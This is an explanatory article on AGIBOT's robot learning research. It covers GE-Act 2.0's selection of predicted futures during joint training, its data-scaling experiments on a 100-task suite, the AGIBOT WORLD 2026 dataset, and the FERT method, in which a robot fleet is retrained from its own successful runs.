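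Comparing movements has the advantage over comparing images that it shows whether an error in the prediction affects the action. A prediction can still lead to the recorded action if a shadow on the wall is different, but not if the hand is on the wrong side, however sharp and realistic the picture is.

The method also depends on one-step prediction to limit computation. Producing four candidates takes four passes through the planner, whereas a generator with ten denoising steps would need 40.

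If the planner shows each side half the time, half of the pairs are mismatched without selection, and the average movement for a right-hand picture is 0. With selection and no scoring mistakes, a pair is mismatched only when all four candidates are on the wrong side, which happens in (1/2)⁴ of cases, or 6.25%. The average movement then becomes 0.9375 × 12 − 0.0625 × 12 = 10.5 centimetres, which clears the bottle.

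### What selection gained on a real robot

The researchers compared the three versions on G2-90D, one of AGIBOT's two-armed robots. Each version started from the same fully pretrained planner and IDM, then went through joint training on 300 hours of data, including 30 hours from this robot. The room and the objects in the test were new. In one task, the robot had to pick up a small block from different places on the table. In the other, it had to pick up one of four objects in front of it: a sponge, an apple, a computer mouse or a remote control.

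| Joint training | Picked up the block | Picked up the named object | Touched only the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted futures only | 3 of 25 | 11 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Original losses kept | 3 of 25 | 9 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| KASO | 10 of 25 | 15 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

Over both tasks, KASO succeeded in 25 of 65 trials and the version without selection in 12. If selection had no effect, a difference this large would arise only about one time in fifty, so selection probably helps. The four-object task alone, with 15 successes against 9, would be weak evidence. The success rates are low partly because the joint training was short, and the researchers do not present them as the finished model's performance.

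The last column doesn't quite fit the explanation. The robot touched only the right object in 38 of 40 trials, with or without selection, but it should often have gone to the wrong one if mismatched pairs had destroyed the link between picture and movement. One likely reason is that the instruction named a single object, so the recording and the prediction usually had the same target. They would then differ in the angle of approach or in when the gripper closes, and averaging those differences could easily spoil a grasp.

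Another explanation is that selection removes bad predictions of any kind. Even when all four futures show the same behaviour, the one with the least blur and the fewest errors will tend to get the lowest score. The experiment isolates the effect of selection, but it can't show whether the benefit comes from matching behaviours or from cleaner training examples. Training on the clearest future, regardless of the recorded action, would help separate the two explanations.

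### Recorded futures and detached futures

The simplest way to avoid the validity gap is never to train the IDM on predictions. *ForceWAM* (2026), which predicts contact forces as well as images, trains its IDM only on recorded futures, with random omissions and disturbances to prepare it for the planner's mistakes. *GIFT* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the action model trains on clean or corrupted recorded futures and uses generated ones when the robot runs.

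Every training pair then matches, but a planner's real errors may not resemble the disturbances the engineers chose. The recorded-only action model in GE-Act 2.0's toy system failed in this way.

The toy system is also the only experiment that compares recorded-only training with KASO. It has four equally common scenes, two of which call for the action +1 and two for −1. The published comparison of all four methods comes from one random starting point. In that run, training on predicted futures alone lost both the variety of scenes and the two actions. Keeping the original losses preserved all four scenes, but the actions gathered around 0. KASO recovered the four scenes and both actions. This matches the theory, but the toy IDM gives a single answer for each scene, so averaging was bound to appear.

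Detaching is a compromise between these methods. The IDM trains on predicted futures, but its error is not passed back to the planner. The IDM therefore adapts to the planner's typical flaws, and the action loss cannot damage the planner. *From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (2026) uses a similar approach, keeping its video generator fixed while several inverse dynamics models and an action network adapt to the generated frames.

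Detaching does not fix the mismatch in the bottle example, however. The IDM still receives a right-hand picture paired with a left-hand action. The planner also no longer learns from errors in the actions.

Engineers could combine selection with detaching, picking the best of four futures while still blocking the error from reaching the planner. AGIBOT's real-robot comparison includes neither this combination nor a recorded-only model. Its results favor selection over no selection, but they don't establish whether training the planner through the IDM is worth the added effort.

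### When the selection goes wrong

KASO uses the IDM to choose the IDM's own training examples, so it would be nearly useless with an untrained IDM. A network that ignored the future would respond identically to all four candidates, so each would score zero and the choice would be random. The resulting mismatched pairs would then train the network to keep ignoring the future.

The researchers address this mostly through the order of training. The IDM trains on 32,000 hours of recorded movement before selection begins, and L_IDM keeps supplying matched pairs afterward. KASO also repeats the selection at every step with the current networks, so an early bad choice does not stay in the training set. In the toy system, where both networks start untrained, predicted futures have no weight for the first 300 of 7,000 steps and reach full weight only after 600.

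The scoring rule offers some protection against errors in the IDM, because it compares the IDM's response to a candidate with its response to the recorded future, not with the recorded action. If the IDM places every hand position two centimetres too far to the right, the error appears in both responses and largely cancels. The researchers do not report how often the winning candidate showed the recorded behaviour, which they could have estimated by decoding a sample of the predicted latents into images.

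KASO has no rejection threshold, so when none of the candidates fits, the one with the lowest score still gets full weight, even if that score is very high. This affects rare behaviours most. Suppose that only 10% of demonstrators pass the bottle on the left and the planner reproduces that proportion. For a recording of someone passing on the left, all four candidates will go right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

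This affects the IDM less than one might expect from that figure. Under these assumptions, when a left-hand future is selected, the recorded action is also left-handed in about 99.7% of cases, compared with 10% without selection. However, left-hand futures make up only 3.4% of the selected pairs instead of 10%, so the IDM gets few examples of them, though nearly all are accurate.

Using sixteen candidates would cut the failures for left-hand recordings from 66% to about 19%, but would require four times as many predictions. A rejection threshold would remove more of the mismatches, but it would also discard training examples from scenes that the planner handles badly, where the IDM may need training most. The toy system used eight candidates and the real model used four. AGIBOT has not published a comparison of different numbers of candidates on a robot.

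### Whether variety helps later reinforcement learning

*GE-Act 2.0* also argues that KASO prepares a model for reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries a task repeatedly and training makes the successful actions more likely. If a shop puts a shelf to the left of the bottle, a policy that has kept both ways round it can discover that the right-hand path works, while a policy that only ever goes left has no successful action to reinforce. The paper contains no reinforcement learning experiment to test this, and it measures the variety of actions only in the toy system.

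The general principle has good support elsewhere. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, define how well a policy π covers the actions of a demonstrator β in a situation s:

π(a | s) ≥ γ · β(a | s), for every action a

If γ is 0.1, the policy may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a given useful action. The paper proves that ordinary imitation can leave γ at zero when demonstrations are few, and that in some tasks no amount of practice will bring such a policy up to the demonstrator's level.

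The remedy adds variety to the robot's actions where there is little data. In the simplest case, with two possible actions and ten demonstrations that all go left, ordinary imitation gives the right-hand path a probability of 0. The remedy instead estimates it as (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 8%, and mixes a small share of this estimate into the ordinary policy. It raised success after 1,000 practice attempts from 59.4% to 74.2% on a simulated lifting task, and from 44.8% to 52.4% on a harder task called Square.

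This only partly supports KASO. Wagenmaker and colleagues analyse a failure involving actions missing from the demonstrations, and KASO can at best preserve the actions that are there. It is also doubtful that the real IDM would lose its variety without KASO. The toy model's IDM collapsed to a single average, but it could give only one answer, and the researchers acknowledge that an IDM that generates actions from noise may keep both paths despite mismatched training.

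*TMRL* (2026) deliberately blurs a policy's inputs so that it uses actions from similar situations. This adds variety, and the resulting policies needed less practice in simulation. A validity gap could have a similar effect by accident. KASO's more distinctive benefit would be that each predicted future still leads to its own movement, so reinforcement learning could change what the robot does by changing which future the planner favors. AGIBOT could test both ideas by running the same reinforcement learning on the models from its 300-hour comparison, with and without selection.

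## Pre-training on up to 30,000 hours of robot data

Before KASO connects them, GE-Act 2.0's planner and inverse dynamics model (IDM) train separately on recordings that an ordinary policy could hardly use. A vision-language-action model needs camera images, an instruction and the robot's commands in every training example. The planner can train without the commands, and the IDM can train without the instruction. AGIBOT's researchers therefore trained the system in stages, with a different mixture of data for each stage.

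### The order of training

The researchers trained the image encoder, CoAE, first and then froze it so that the planner and the IDM would work with the same latents when combined.

The researchers trained the planner on 39,000 hours of video with instructions. Some of this video shows people at work, filmed from their own point of view. Such a clip needs only a caption, such as "put the cup on the shelf", to be a complete example for the planner. In 5% of the examples, the researchers replaced the instruction with a picture of the goal.

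The IDM trained on 32,000 hours of robot movements, including failed attempts and recordings of robots in service. If a robot reaches for a cup and knocks it over, a policy that imitates the recording learns to knock over cups. The IDM learns only which joint movements lead from the standing cup to the fallen one, so it can use failed attempts as well as successful ones. The recordings also don't need descriptions of what the robot was supposed to do.

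In the last stage, both networks trained together with KASO on 30,000 hours of demonstrations that had images, instructions and commands. The totals for the three stages add up to 101,000 hours, but they probably overlap a good deal, since a fully labelled demonstration can be used at every stage. The frozen vision-language model that processes the instruction has 2.7 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the planner and the IDM combined.

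The recordings came from three types of AGIBOT robot (G1-OP, G2-OP and G2-90D), simulation, public robot datasets and video of people. G1-OP supplied more than half of the joint-training data, while G2-90D supplied less than 2%, or under 600 hours.

### AGIBOT WORLD 2026 and the training of GO-3 Preview

AGIBOT has given no comparable breakdown for GO-3 Preview. NetEase presents the AGIBOT WORLD 2026 dataset as support for the model's pre-training but does not say that the model trained on it. *GE-Act 2.0* does not name the dataset.

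AGIBOT WORLD 2026 consists of recordings of the company's G2 robot, which people steer by remote control in real shops, homes and other everyday places. The operators decide as they go which objects to take and in what order, so the recordings vary more than in the many robot datasets where operators repeat a scripted movement. The Robot Report's *AGIBOT WORLD 2026 dataset is open-source to accelerate embodied AI development* (2026) dates the release of the first of five planned parts to 7 April. According to AGIBOT, this part contained hundreds of hours of recordings, mostly from commercial and service settings.

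The labels are unusually detailed. In an example on the dataset's Hugging Face page, a robot moves drinks and yogurts from a shopping cart to the fifth shelf of a refrigerated cabinet. One label describes the whole subtask. Others give the start and end of each step, such as the left arm picking up a drink with a red cap, and include a box around the object in the camera image. GE-Act 2.0 trained on recordings cut into captioned steps in much the same way, so the format would suit its planner and its joint training.

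The second part, which AGIBOT (2026) announced in June, would suit the IDM better. To collect it, operators explored how objects behave and recorded missed grasps, collisions, dropped objects and splashed liquids along with the successes. A third part, with data for reinforcement learning, followed in September.

The dataset's size is hard to reconcile with the figure of a million entries in the launch coverage. A million one-minute recordings would last about 16,700 hours, far more than the hundreds of hours in the first release. The million may count shorter segments, or recordings that AGIBOT has yet to publish. GO-3 Preview may well have trained on some of this material, but if it used anything like the 30,000 hours that GE-Act 2.0 did, the April release could only be a small part of the total.

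AGIBOT also has access to a much larger collection. Gasgoo's *After 1 Million Hours, Why Are Robots Still "Hungry"?* (2026) reports that Maniformer, a company that grew out of AGIBOT, announced a million hours of data on 31 August. The data covers more than 500 types of task and is not tied to a particular robot. The GE-Act 2.0 team thanks Maniformer for technical support with data, but there is no public evidence that this collection was used to train either model.

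### A test with one hundred tasks

To test the effect of more joint-training data, AGIBOT's researchers trained four versions of GE-Act 2.0 on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours. Each larger set contained the smaller ones and kept roughly the same mixture of sources. All four versions started from the same planner and IDM. Even the "300-hour" model had therefore already benefited from the tens of thousands of hours used in the separate stages, so the experiment measures only the effect of more data in the last stage.

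The researchers tested each version on 100 tasks in 20 skill groups. Some tasks were simple, such as picking up an apple or pushing a block to the left. Others needed both arms or a precise grip, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, putting a plug into a power strip or unzipping a pencil case. Each task had a fixed criterion for success, such as a lid being fully closed.

Every version attempted every task ten times on G1-OP and ten times on G2-90D, for a total of 8,000 trials. The researchers did no fine-tuning for the tasks and used one set of parameters for the whole suite. The training data covered the skills being tested, such as wiping (824 hours), but not the rooms, backgrounds, lighting or individual objects. The test therefore shows whether a robot that has learned to wipe can wipe an unfamiliar plate in an unfamiliar room.

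| Joint-training data | G1-OP success | Points per tenfold increase since the previous size | G2-90D success | Points per tenfold increase since the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | – | 13.4% | – |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 9.1 | 21.0% | 12.6 |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 7.6 | 23.5% | 4.0 |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 21.6 | 31.1% | 9.8 |

Each percentage is an average over 1,000 trials, with a chance error of about one percentage point. The overall rise on both robots is far too large to be luck, but the step from 21.0% to 23.5% on G2-90D is less certain. The model was also trained only once at each data size, so the one-point error doesn't include variation between training runs.

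The gains were spread across many tasks and skills. On G1-OP, the number of tasks with at least one success rose from 39 to 76, and 19 of the 20 skill groups improved. On G2-90D, that number rose from 24 to 72, and 18 groups improved.

The result for G2-90D suggests that the robot benefited from recordings of other robots. It succeeded in 20.0% of the flipping trials with only 1.2 hours of its own flipping data, and in 34.0% of the trials of passing an object from one hand to the other with 3.9 hours. However, the amount of G2-90D data also grew with the training set, from under 6 hours in the smallest set to under 600 in the largest. Keeping the G2-90D recordings constant and adding only recordings of other robots would test the benefit more directly. The flipping successes also came from only two of the six tasks, turning over a coaster and closing an open book, and the robot failed every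 trial of the other four.

### Why the line cannot be extended safely

From 300 to 30,000 hours is two tenfold increases, so the average gain per tenfold increase on G1-OP is:

(44.1 − 17.1) / 2 = 13.5 percentage points

For G2-90D it is about 8.9. A straight line through the first and last G1-OP results would be:

success = 17.1 + 13.5 · log₁₀(hours / 300)

The line predicts 57.6% at 300,000 hours, but it is inaccurate even within the measured range, where it gives 33.6% for the 5,000-hour model, which scored 27.3%. Extending the steeper last stretch instead would give about 66% at 300,000 hours. Extrapolating from only the results up to 5,000 hours would have predicted about 33% for the 30,000-hour model, which scored 44.1%. Any such line would also eventually pass 100%, which is impossible for a success rate.

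Part of the late jump came from 25 tasks that had no successes on G1-OP at 5,000 hours and at least one at 30,000. These tasks supplied 7.2 of the 16.8 points gained in that step. Uncapping a pen went from 0 of 10 at each of the three smaller data sizes to 8 of 10, and setting fallen bottles and cups upright went from 0% to 30%. The model may have been improving at such tasks all along in ways the success rate does not record, such as better approaches and near misses. The average score so far doesn't show whether the next tenfold increase in data would bring first successes on another group of tasks or mostly improve those the robot already does well.

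The amount of training differed too. Each run ended after one pass through its data or when it reached the computing limit, so the larger datasets generally came with longer training. *GE-Act 2.0* acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of data, so the 13.5 points cannot be attributed to the recordings alone. Varying data and computing together may still be the right approach for a company that wants to know what a bigger project would bring.

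An earlier result for GO-1, the first model in AGIBOT's series, looks tidier. GO-1 improved with the number of training recordings along a power law, a curve that becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the curve and the results as the data grew from 9,200 to 1 million recordings. But there were only three dataset sizes, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The four test tasks were also already in the training data, whereas GE-Act 2.0 was tested with new objects and rooms. AGIBOT carried out the project with the University of Hong Kong and two Shanghai research institutes, according to *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), so the result isn't independent confirmation.

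Results from the same project suggest that the quality of recordings can matter more than the number of hours. The researchers trained RDT, an existing robot policy, on different datasets and scored how much of each task it completed. In unfamiliar conditions, it scored 0.67 after training on AGIBOT's data and 0.38 after training on Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many laboratories. According to OpenDriveLab, even an early AGIBOT set of 236 hours gave better results than about 2,000 hours of the pooled data. A forecast based on hours therefore depends on the next 270,000 hours being as good as the first 30,000.

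### Choosing which data to collect

Skills improved very unevenly, and *GE-Act 2.0* relates this to how often each one appears in the training data. The researchers counted the hours of every skill across all robots and compared them with G1-OP's success after training on the full 30,000 hours. These six groups show the range:

| Skill | Hours in the training data | G1-OP success |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe | 824.1 | 76.7% |
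| Stack | 756.2 | 41.4% |
| Pass between hands | 590.8 | 70.0% |
| Set upright | 510.5 | 30.0% |
| Sweep | 64.6 | 3.3% |
| Zip or unzip | 16.4 | 0% |

The full comparison covers 19 groups. The researchers left out closing lids because it is mechanically easy. They put the hours on a logarithmic scale and converted each success rate p to a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where progress in percentage points is slow. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.80. Its square is 0.64, so differences in hours go along with about 64% of the variation in the logits. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the two rankings and so does not depend on the choice of scale, was 0.85.

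On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in hours adds 1.94 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of success by about seven and would raise a 10% success rate to about 44%. On this estimate, anyone who can record only a limited number of extra hours would gain more by recording rare skills. For example, 580 more hours of sweeping would raise AGIBOT's total for that skill tenfold and its success rate from 3.3% to about 19%, while the same number of extra hours of wiping would raise that skill's success rate from 76.7% to about 84%.

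The estimate assumes that more hours cause more success. Some of the correlation probably arises because easy skills are quick to demonstrate, so operators record more of them. The researchers give sweeping and wiping as an example of similar movements with different amounts of data, but the fitted line explains only part of the gap between them. With as many hours as wiping, sweeping would rise along that line to about 23%, far below wiping's 77%. The researchers point out that skills also improved as the whole dataset grew, which difficulty alone can't explain. But every skill's data grew at once, so this doesn't show that sweeping needs more hours of sweeping in particular. Adding several hundred hours of sweeping and changing nothing else would test this directly.

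Hours per skill also give only a rough idea of what data is missing. On G1-OP, the robot stacked coasters in 10 of 10 trials but cola cans in only 1 of 10. It passed an orange ball from hand to hand in every trial but never managed to pass a Rubik's cube. The model clearly lacks practice with stacks that topple easily or lids that have to fit, but a manager who saw only the 756 hours of stacking might conclude that the skill needed no more attention.

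### Skills that did not improve

No version of the model succeeded with zips in 240 trials on both robots. The robot has to pinch a small slider and pull it steadily along its track while the other arm holds the bag, and the model had very little zip data to learn from. CoAE's heavy compression may also contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the effect of scarce data.

Folding on G2-90D was the other exception, with three successes in 40 trials at 300 hours and one at 30,000. These counts are too small to establish a real decline. On G1-OP, successes at folding a towel with one arm rose from 0 to 5 in 10, while successes at folding a rag twice stayed at zero.

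Some failures depend on the robot's gripper. G2-90D did better than G1-OP at shaking and stirring (32.5% against 12.5%), despite having a much smaller share of the data. Its wider gripper holds large containers firmly, while G1-OP often dropped them. More recordings might teach G1-OP a safer grip, but its gripper would still be narrower.

### Following the instruction

The test with several plausible objects on the table used the 30,000-hour model on G1-OP. The researchers wrote 59 instructions, 33 for picking up an object and 26 for putting one down, and ran each five times. They limited the test to these two skills because the robot performs them most reliably, so a mistake would more likely come from misunderstanding the instruction.

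| The instruction refers to | Share of training instructions | Touched only the right object | Touched only the right container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour | 29.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Position (left, right, near, far) | 13.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Size | 0.96% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Shape | 0.67% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Order (middle, second from the left) | 0.13% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

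(The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can mention both a colour and a position.)

The robot completed the whole movement in 215 of the 295 trials, or 72.9%. In 50 of the 80 failures, it either didn't reach the right object or container or also reached a wrong one. In the other 30, it went to the right place but didn't complete the movement.

The robot made size errors mainly in particular arrangements. It picked the largest and smallest blocks every time, but in one layout it never picked the medium one. In another test, it never put its object into the smallest container. When it had to choose a cup by position, it chose the second from the left or right in none of ten attempts and the middle one in two of five.

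As with skills, the robot did worst on the rarest kind of instruction. Shape is an exception. It is rarer than size, yet the robot got it right 90% of the time. This is probably because the model can tell whether an object is round by looking at that object alone, while "second from the left" requires it to compare several identical cups and count. The training data has roughly 4,800 such instructions among 3.7 million segments of picking and placing. More examples of ordered rows might help, and they would be easy to collect because the robot already knows the movements.

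GE-Act 2.0 showed a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in a simulated test of ten kinds of instruction. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's own demonstrations, it averaged 0.770 out of 1, just ahead of the next model's 0.757. It led on four of the ten tasks, including those that tested common sense and the word "or", and trailed on numbers, shapes and sizes.

The researchers also changed the instruction mid-movement. When the gripper was already at a green cup, they told the robot to take the blue one, then the orange one. Each time, the robot briefly continued towards the old target before turning away, and it finally picked up the orange cup. Earlier, weaker versions had often continued with the first object, probably because recordings in which a hand reaches a cup nearly always end with the hand grasping it. *GE-Act 2.0* presents these as single demonstrations and gives no success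 rate.

### "Out of the box" on hundreds of tasks

The 100-task suite is the closest published test, for a model of this design, of the launch claim about hundreds of tasks. Its average of 44.1% combines very different results across tasks. On G1-OP, the 30,000-hour model succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials on 27 tasks, in 1 to 7 trials on 49, and in none on 24. On G2-90D, only 12 tasks had at least 8 successes in 10 trials, and 28 had none.

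Whether this counts as working out of the box depends on the success rate required. If one success in ten is enough, G1-OP can do 76 of the 100 tasks, and that number could soon reach the hundreds on a longer list of mostly easy tasks. A customer would expect a higher success rate, but the test can't identify which tasks a shop could leave to the robot, because even a perfect score over ten trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

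GO-3 Preview is the later model and may be considerably better than GE-Act 2.0. To support the claim, AGIBOT would need to publish the list of tasks and the success rate for each, measured without fine-tuning and in rooms the model has not seen.

Real jobs also combine several skills. If a robot has to complete five steps and succeeds at each 80% of the time, it will finish the whole job in about 33% of attempts (0.8⁵), unless it notices a failed step and tries again. GE-Act 2.0's developers leave the planning and memory needed for such jobs to a separate system.

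## Retraining a shared policy from the fleet's own successes and failures

AGIBOT's phone-box packing task has ten steps. To complete 98% of the boxes, a robot has to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. The purpose of post-training is to reach that level on a chosen job.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a joint paper from Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and the computing company Infinigence AI, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu, Hao Lin and colleagues describe Collective Experience Learning (CEL), a method in which robots doing the same job pool recordings of their attempts to improve one shared policy. The experiments used π0, but some of the researchers also worked on GO-3 Preview. Yao Maoqing, who unveiled GO-3 Preview, is a corresponding author of the paper, and Ren Guanghui, who led AGIBOT's part of the project, explained GO-3's training stages at the launch event.

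### Who supplies the correct actions

To train a policy by imitation, engineers need recordings of actions worth copying. These can come from people demonstrating the job, people stepping in when the robot goes wrong, or the robot's own successful runs. The third part of AGIBOT WORLD 2026 contains all three kinds. According to Ziniu News's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026), it covers 14 tasks, such as plugging in a network cable and opening a door with a key.

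Demonstrations contain few recoveries from mistakes, because skilled operators seldom make the mistakes the policy makes. Human corrections can supply these recoveries, but someone has to watch the robot and know how to steer it. Wallstreetcn's *从人工示教到同伴经验复用* (2026) points out that a company can deploy hundreds of robots but cannot add experienced operators as quickly.

The robot's own runs need no steering, and they start from positions the policy actually reaches, but they contain only what the policy can already do. CEL therefore uses all three sources in turn, ending with the robots' own runs.

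### The human teaching that comes first

The researchers first fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of each job, using the same kind of flow-matching loss as GE-Act 2.0's inverse dynamics model. Each chunk has 30 actions of 16 numbers and covers one second.

They then used HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation). The robots work on their own while people watch, take over when something goes wrong and hand back control afterwards. Training uses only the actions that people supplied, and only from runs that ended in success. A chunk starting at time t qualifies if this product is 1:

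χ_t = m_t · m_{t+1} · … · m_{t+29}

Here m is 1 for a human action and 0 for a policy action. If a person steers for four seconds, or 120 actions, 91 starting points qualify (120 − 30 + 1). The researchers discard the first few starting points because people tend to hesitate or jerk the controls just after taking over.

Another filter ignores the roughly 5–10% of samples on which the policy's error is unusually large. This removes some clumsy steering, but it may also remove the rare corrections that the policy needs most. *Learning from Fleet Experience* acknowledges that a large error does not prove that the human action was wrong.

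This stage took a lot of human work. In the correction data, people controlled the robot 58.4% of the time for phone packing and 74.6% of the time for flower arranging. The phone-packing data covers 978 successful runs. At two to three minutes per run, people spent 19 to 29 hours controlling the robot for that task.

Human corrections raised average success on the five test jobs from 36.3% to 81.0% before the robots began to learn from one another. The headline claim in Ziniu News's *机器人不用人教了，96台“教学相长”把活干成？* (2026) that no human taught the robots therefore applies only to the last stage of training.

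The last stage also depends on starting from the corrected policy. A robot finishes a phone-packing attempt about every four minutes, so 16 robots make about 240 attempts an hour. The policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded 1.7% of the time, so about four of those attempts would succeed, compared with about 190 using the corrected policy.

### Recording attempts so that a computer can compare them

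The last stage uses an algorithm called failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT). The robots now work without anyone steering them, and an operator labels each finished attempt a success or a failure. Successful attempts go into a shared buffer, which drops its oldest recordings as new ones arrive. The buffer does not include the earlier demonstrations and corrections.

A phone-packing run has about 3,500 time steps but only one label, so the label on a failed run does not show which action caused the failure. FERT searches the successful runs for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure.

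To compare moments, the computer needs a description of each frame. A frozen copy of the policy's image network turns each of the three camera images into a 16 × 16 grid of features. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 leaves a 4 × 4 grid for each camera. The computer joins the three grids into one long list h and adds a list s of joint and gripper positions:

z = [ h / ‖h‖ ; s / ‖s‖ ]

Dividing each list by its length gives the images and the posture equal weight. Without this step, thousands of image features could outweigh the 16 position numbers. The full formula also guards against division by zero. The distance between two frames is ‖z_i − z_j‖, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as their scenes or postures differ more.

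The image network stays frozen during this stage. If it changed along with the policy, the description of a successful run from an hour ago could no longer be compared with that of a new failure.

### Finding the same moment in a successful run

The query is a video clip of up to 90 frames (three seconds at 30 frames a second) that ends 10 frames, or a third of a second, before the failed run does. The gap leaves out frames in which the lid has already fallen and the operator is about to end the attempt.

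Two robots rarely move at exactly the same speed, so FERT uses dynamic time warping, a method that matches two sequences while allowing one to stretch. If p_i is the successful frame matched to query frame i, then:

p_i − p_{i−1} is 1 or 2

The match can begin anywhere in the successful run, but it always moves forward, by one or two frames at a time. The computer finds the cheapest match by filling in a table of cumulative costs D from the frame distances d:

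D(0, j) = d(0, j)

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j−2) }

Suppose that the query has three frames, F0 to F2, and the successful run has five, S0 to S4. The distances might be:

| Distance | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| F1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| F2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first row of cumulative costs is a copy of the first row of distances. For F1 and S3, the match could have come from S2 (cost 0.5) or S1 (cost 0.2). The cheaper choice gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Filling in the other cells in the same way produces:

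| Cumulative cost | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| F1 | – | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| F2 | – | – | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The lowest total in the last row is 0.7, or 0.23 per frame. Tracing back from it matches F0 to S1, F1 to S3 and F2 to S4. On its own, F2 looks most like S0, at a distance of 0.1, but S0 comes before the frames matched to F0 and F1. A hand approaching a box and a hand leaving it can look the same in a single image, but the order of the frames distinguishes them.

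The step rule allows a successful robot to move at half the failing robot's speed, but not faster than the failing robot. If the failing robot hovered over the box for three seconds, successful robots that did not pause will match it poorly.

FERT keeps the best match from each successful run, selects the ten runs with the lowest cost per frame and extends each matched stretch by one second at both ends. The query stops before the failure, so the matched frames may show both robots still doing much the same thing. The extra second at the end is probably more useful than the one at the start because it shows what the successful robot did next, which is the part worth learning. With the extension, a full query retrieves between five and eight seconds from each run.

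The search compares every third query frame with every third frame of every stored run, which made it about six times faster than comparing all the frames.

### Practising the difficult moments more often

Each chunk in the buffer has a priority w, which determines how often training uses it. A new chunk starts at 0.5. After each search, its priority changes as follows:

new w = 0.88 · old w + share of the chunk inside the retrieved stretches

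If a chunk with priority 0.5 lies entirely inside one retrieved stretch, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. A chunk with the same starting priority outside every stretch falls to 0.44, so training uses the first chunk 3.3 times as often. A chunk loses half its priority after five or six searches that don't retrieve it. Training therefore shifts to other steps once the robots stop failing at one, although newly recorded runs keep adding some examples of every step.

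Repeated failures can greatly change which frames the policy trains on. The computing process that serves four robots keeps 350,000 frames, about 100 phone-packing runs. Suppose that 20 failures in a row all increase sampling from the same ten stretches of 200 frames each, and no new runs arrive. These stretches make up 0.6% of the buffer, but they would supply about 2% of the training samples after the first failure and roughly half after the twentieth. This shift is intended, but the policy could start copying the quirks of ten particular runs.

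The training loss is a weighted form of ordinary imitation:

L = − Σ (w_i / Σ w) · log π(A_i | o_i, g)

A_i is a chunk of actions from a successful run, o_i is what that robot observed when the chunk began, and g is the instruction. For a policy such as π0, which produces actions from noise, calculating the exact probability π takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use the flow-matching loss instead. The robots receive an updated policy every 500 training steps, and one FERT run takes seven to eight hours.

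FERT searches the fleet's experience only during training. A robot at work uses the updated policy and has no stored experience to look up. Wallstreetcn's account suggests instead that a robot searches other robots' experience when it meets a familiar difficulty.

FERT leaves actions from failed runs out of the loss, because training on them would make the policy more likely to repeat them. A failed run may contain nine good steps and one bad one, but its label doesn't show which is which, so FERT discards the good steps too. RECAP, one of the methods the researchers compared with FERT, can also learn from failed runs because it trains a second network to estimate which actions made success more likely. That estimate can be wrong, and FERT avoids that risk because it doesn't use one.

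A successful run can also contain mistakes. The evaluation rules for phone packing allow two missed grasps and end the attempt on the third. If operators were as lenient during training, some of the runs that FERT copies include missed grasps. Since the search favors moments close to a failure, it may find quite a few of these misses. The policy would then learn the miss as well as the useful recovery.

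### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper proves that a small training step with FERT's priorities raises the success rate J by more than a step that uses all successful runs equally, which in turn is better than no step:

J(FERT) > J(equal weights) > J(before)

The second inequality holds because a policy's successes contain more of the actions that lead to success than its failures do, so copying the successful attempts improves the policy.

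For the first inequality, the researchers model a job as a series of independent stages. Stage k fails at a rate φ_k among the attempts that reach it, and the job succeeds only if every stage does:

J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φ_n)

In this model, the benefit of training on a successful example from stage k is proportional to φ_k². The rate is squared because a policy that almost always succeeds at a stage learns little from one more success there, and improving that stage does little for the job as a whole.

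If three stages have failure rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, the squares of those rates are 0.0004, 0.0025 and 0.04, so an example from the third stage brings 100 times the benefit of one from the first. With equal weights, the average benefit is 0.0143 (leaving out a common factor). With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, it is 0.0272, nearly twice as much.

The proof assumes, but does not show, that the search gives more weight to stages with higher failure rates. The search might not do this, because fewer attempts reach the later stages. If 30% of attempts fail at the first stage, only 70% reach the second, so a 35% failure rate there produces failures in 24.5% of all attempts. The first stage then generates more queries even though the second is harder. This distortion should be small at the success rates from which FERT started, because most attempts reach every stage.

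The theorem's other assumptions are further from practice. It treats every run in the buffer as if the current policy had produced it, although the buffer holds runs from older policies. It also gives each stage its own adjustable parameter and considers a single small step, whereas in practice one network controls all the stages and training takes thousands of steps.

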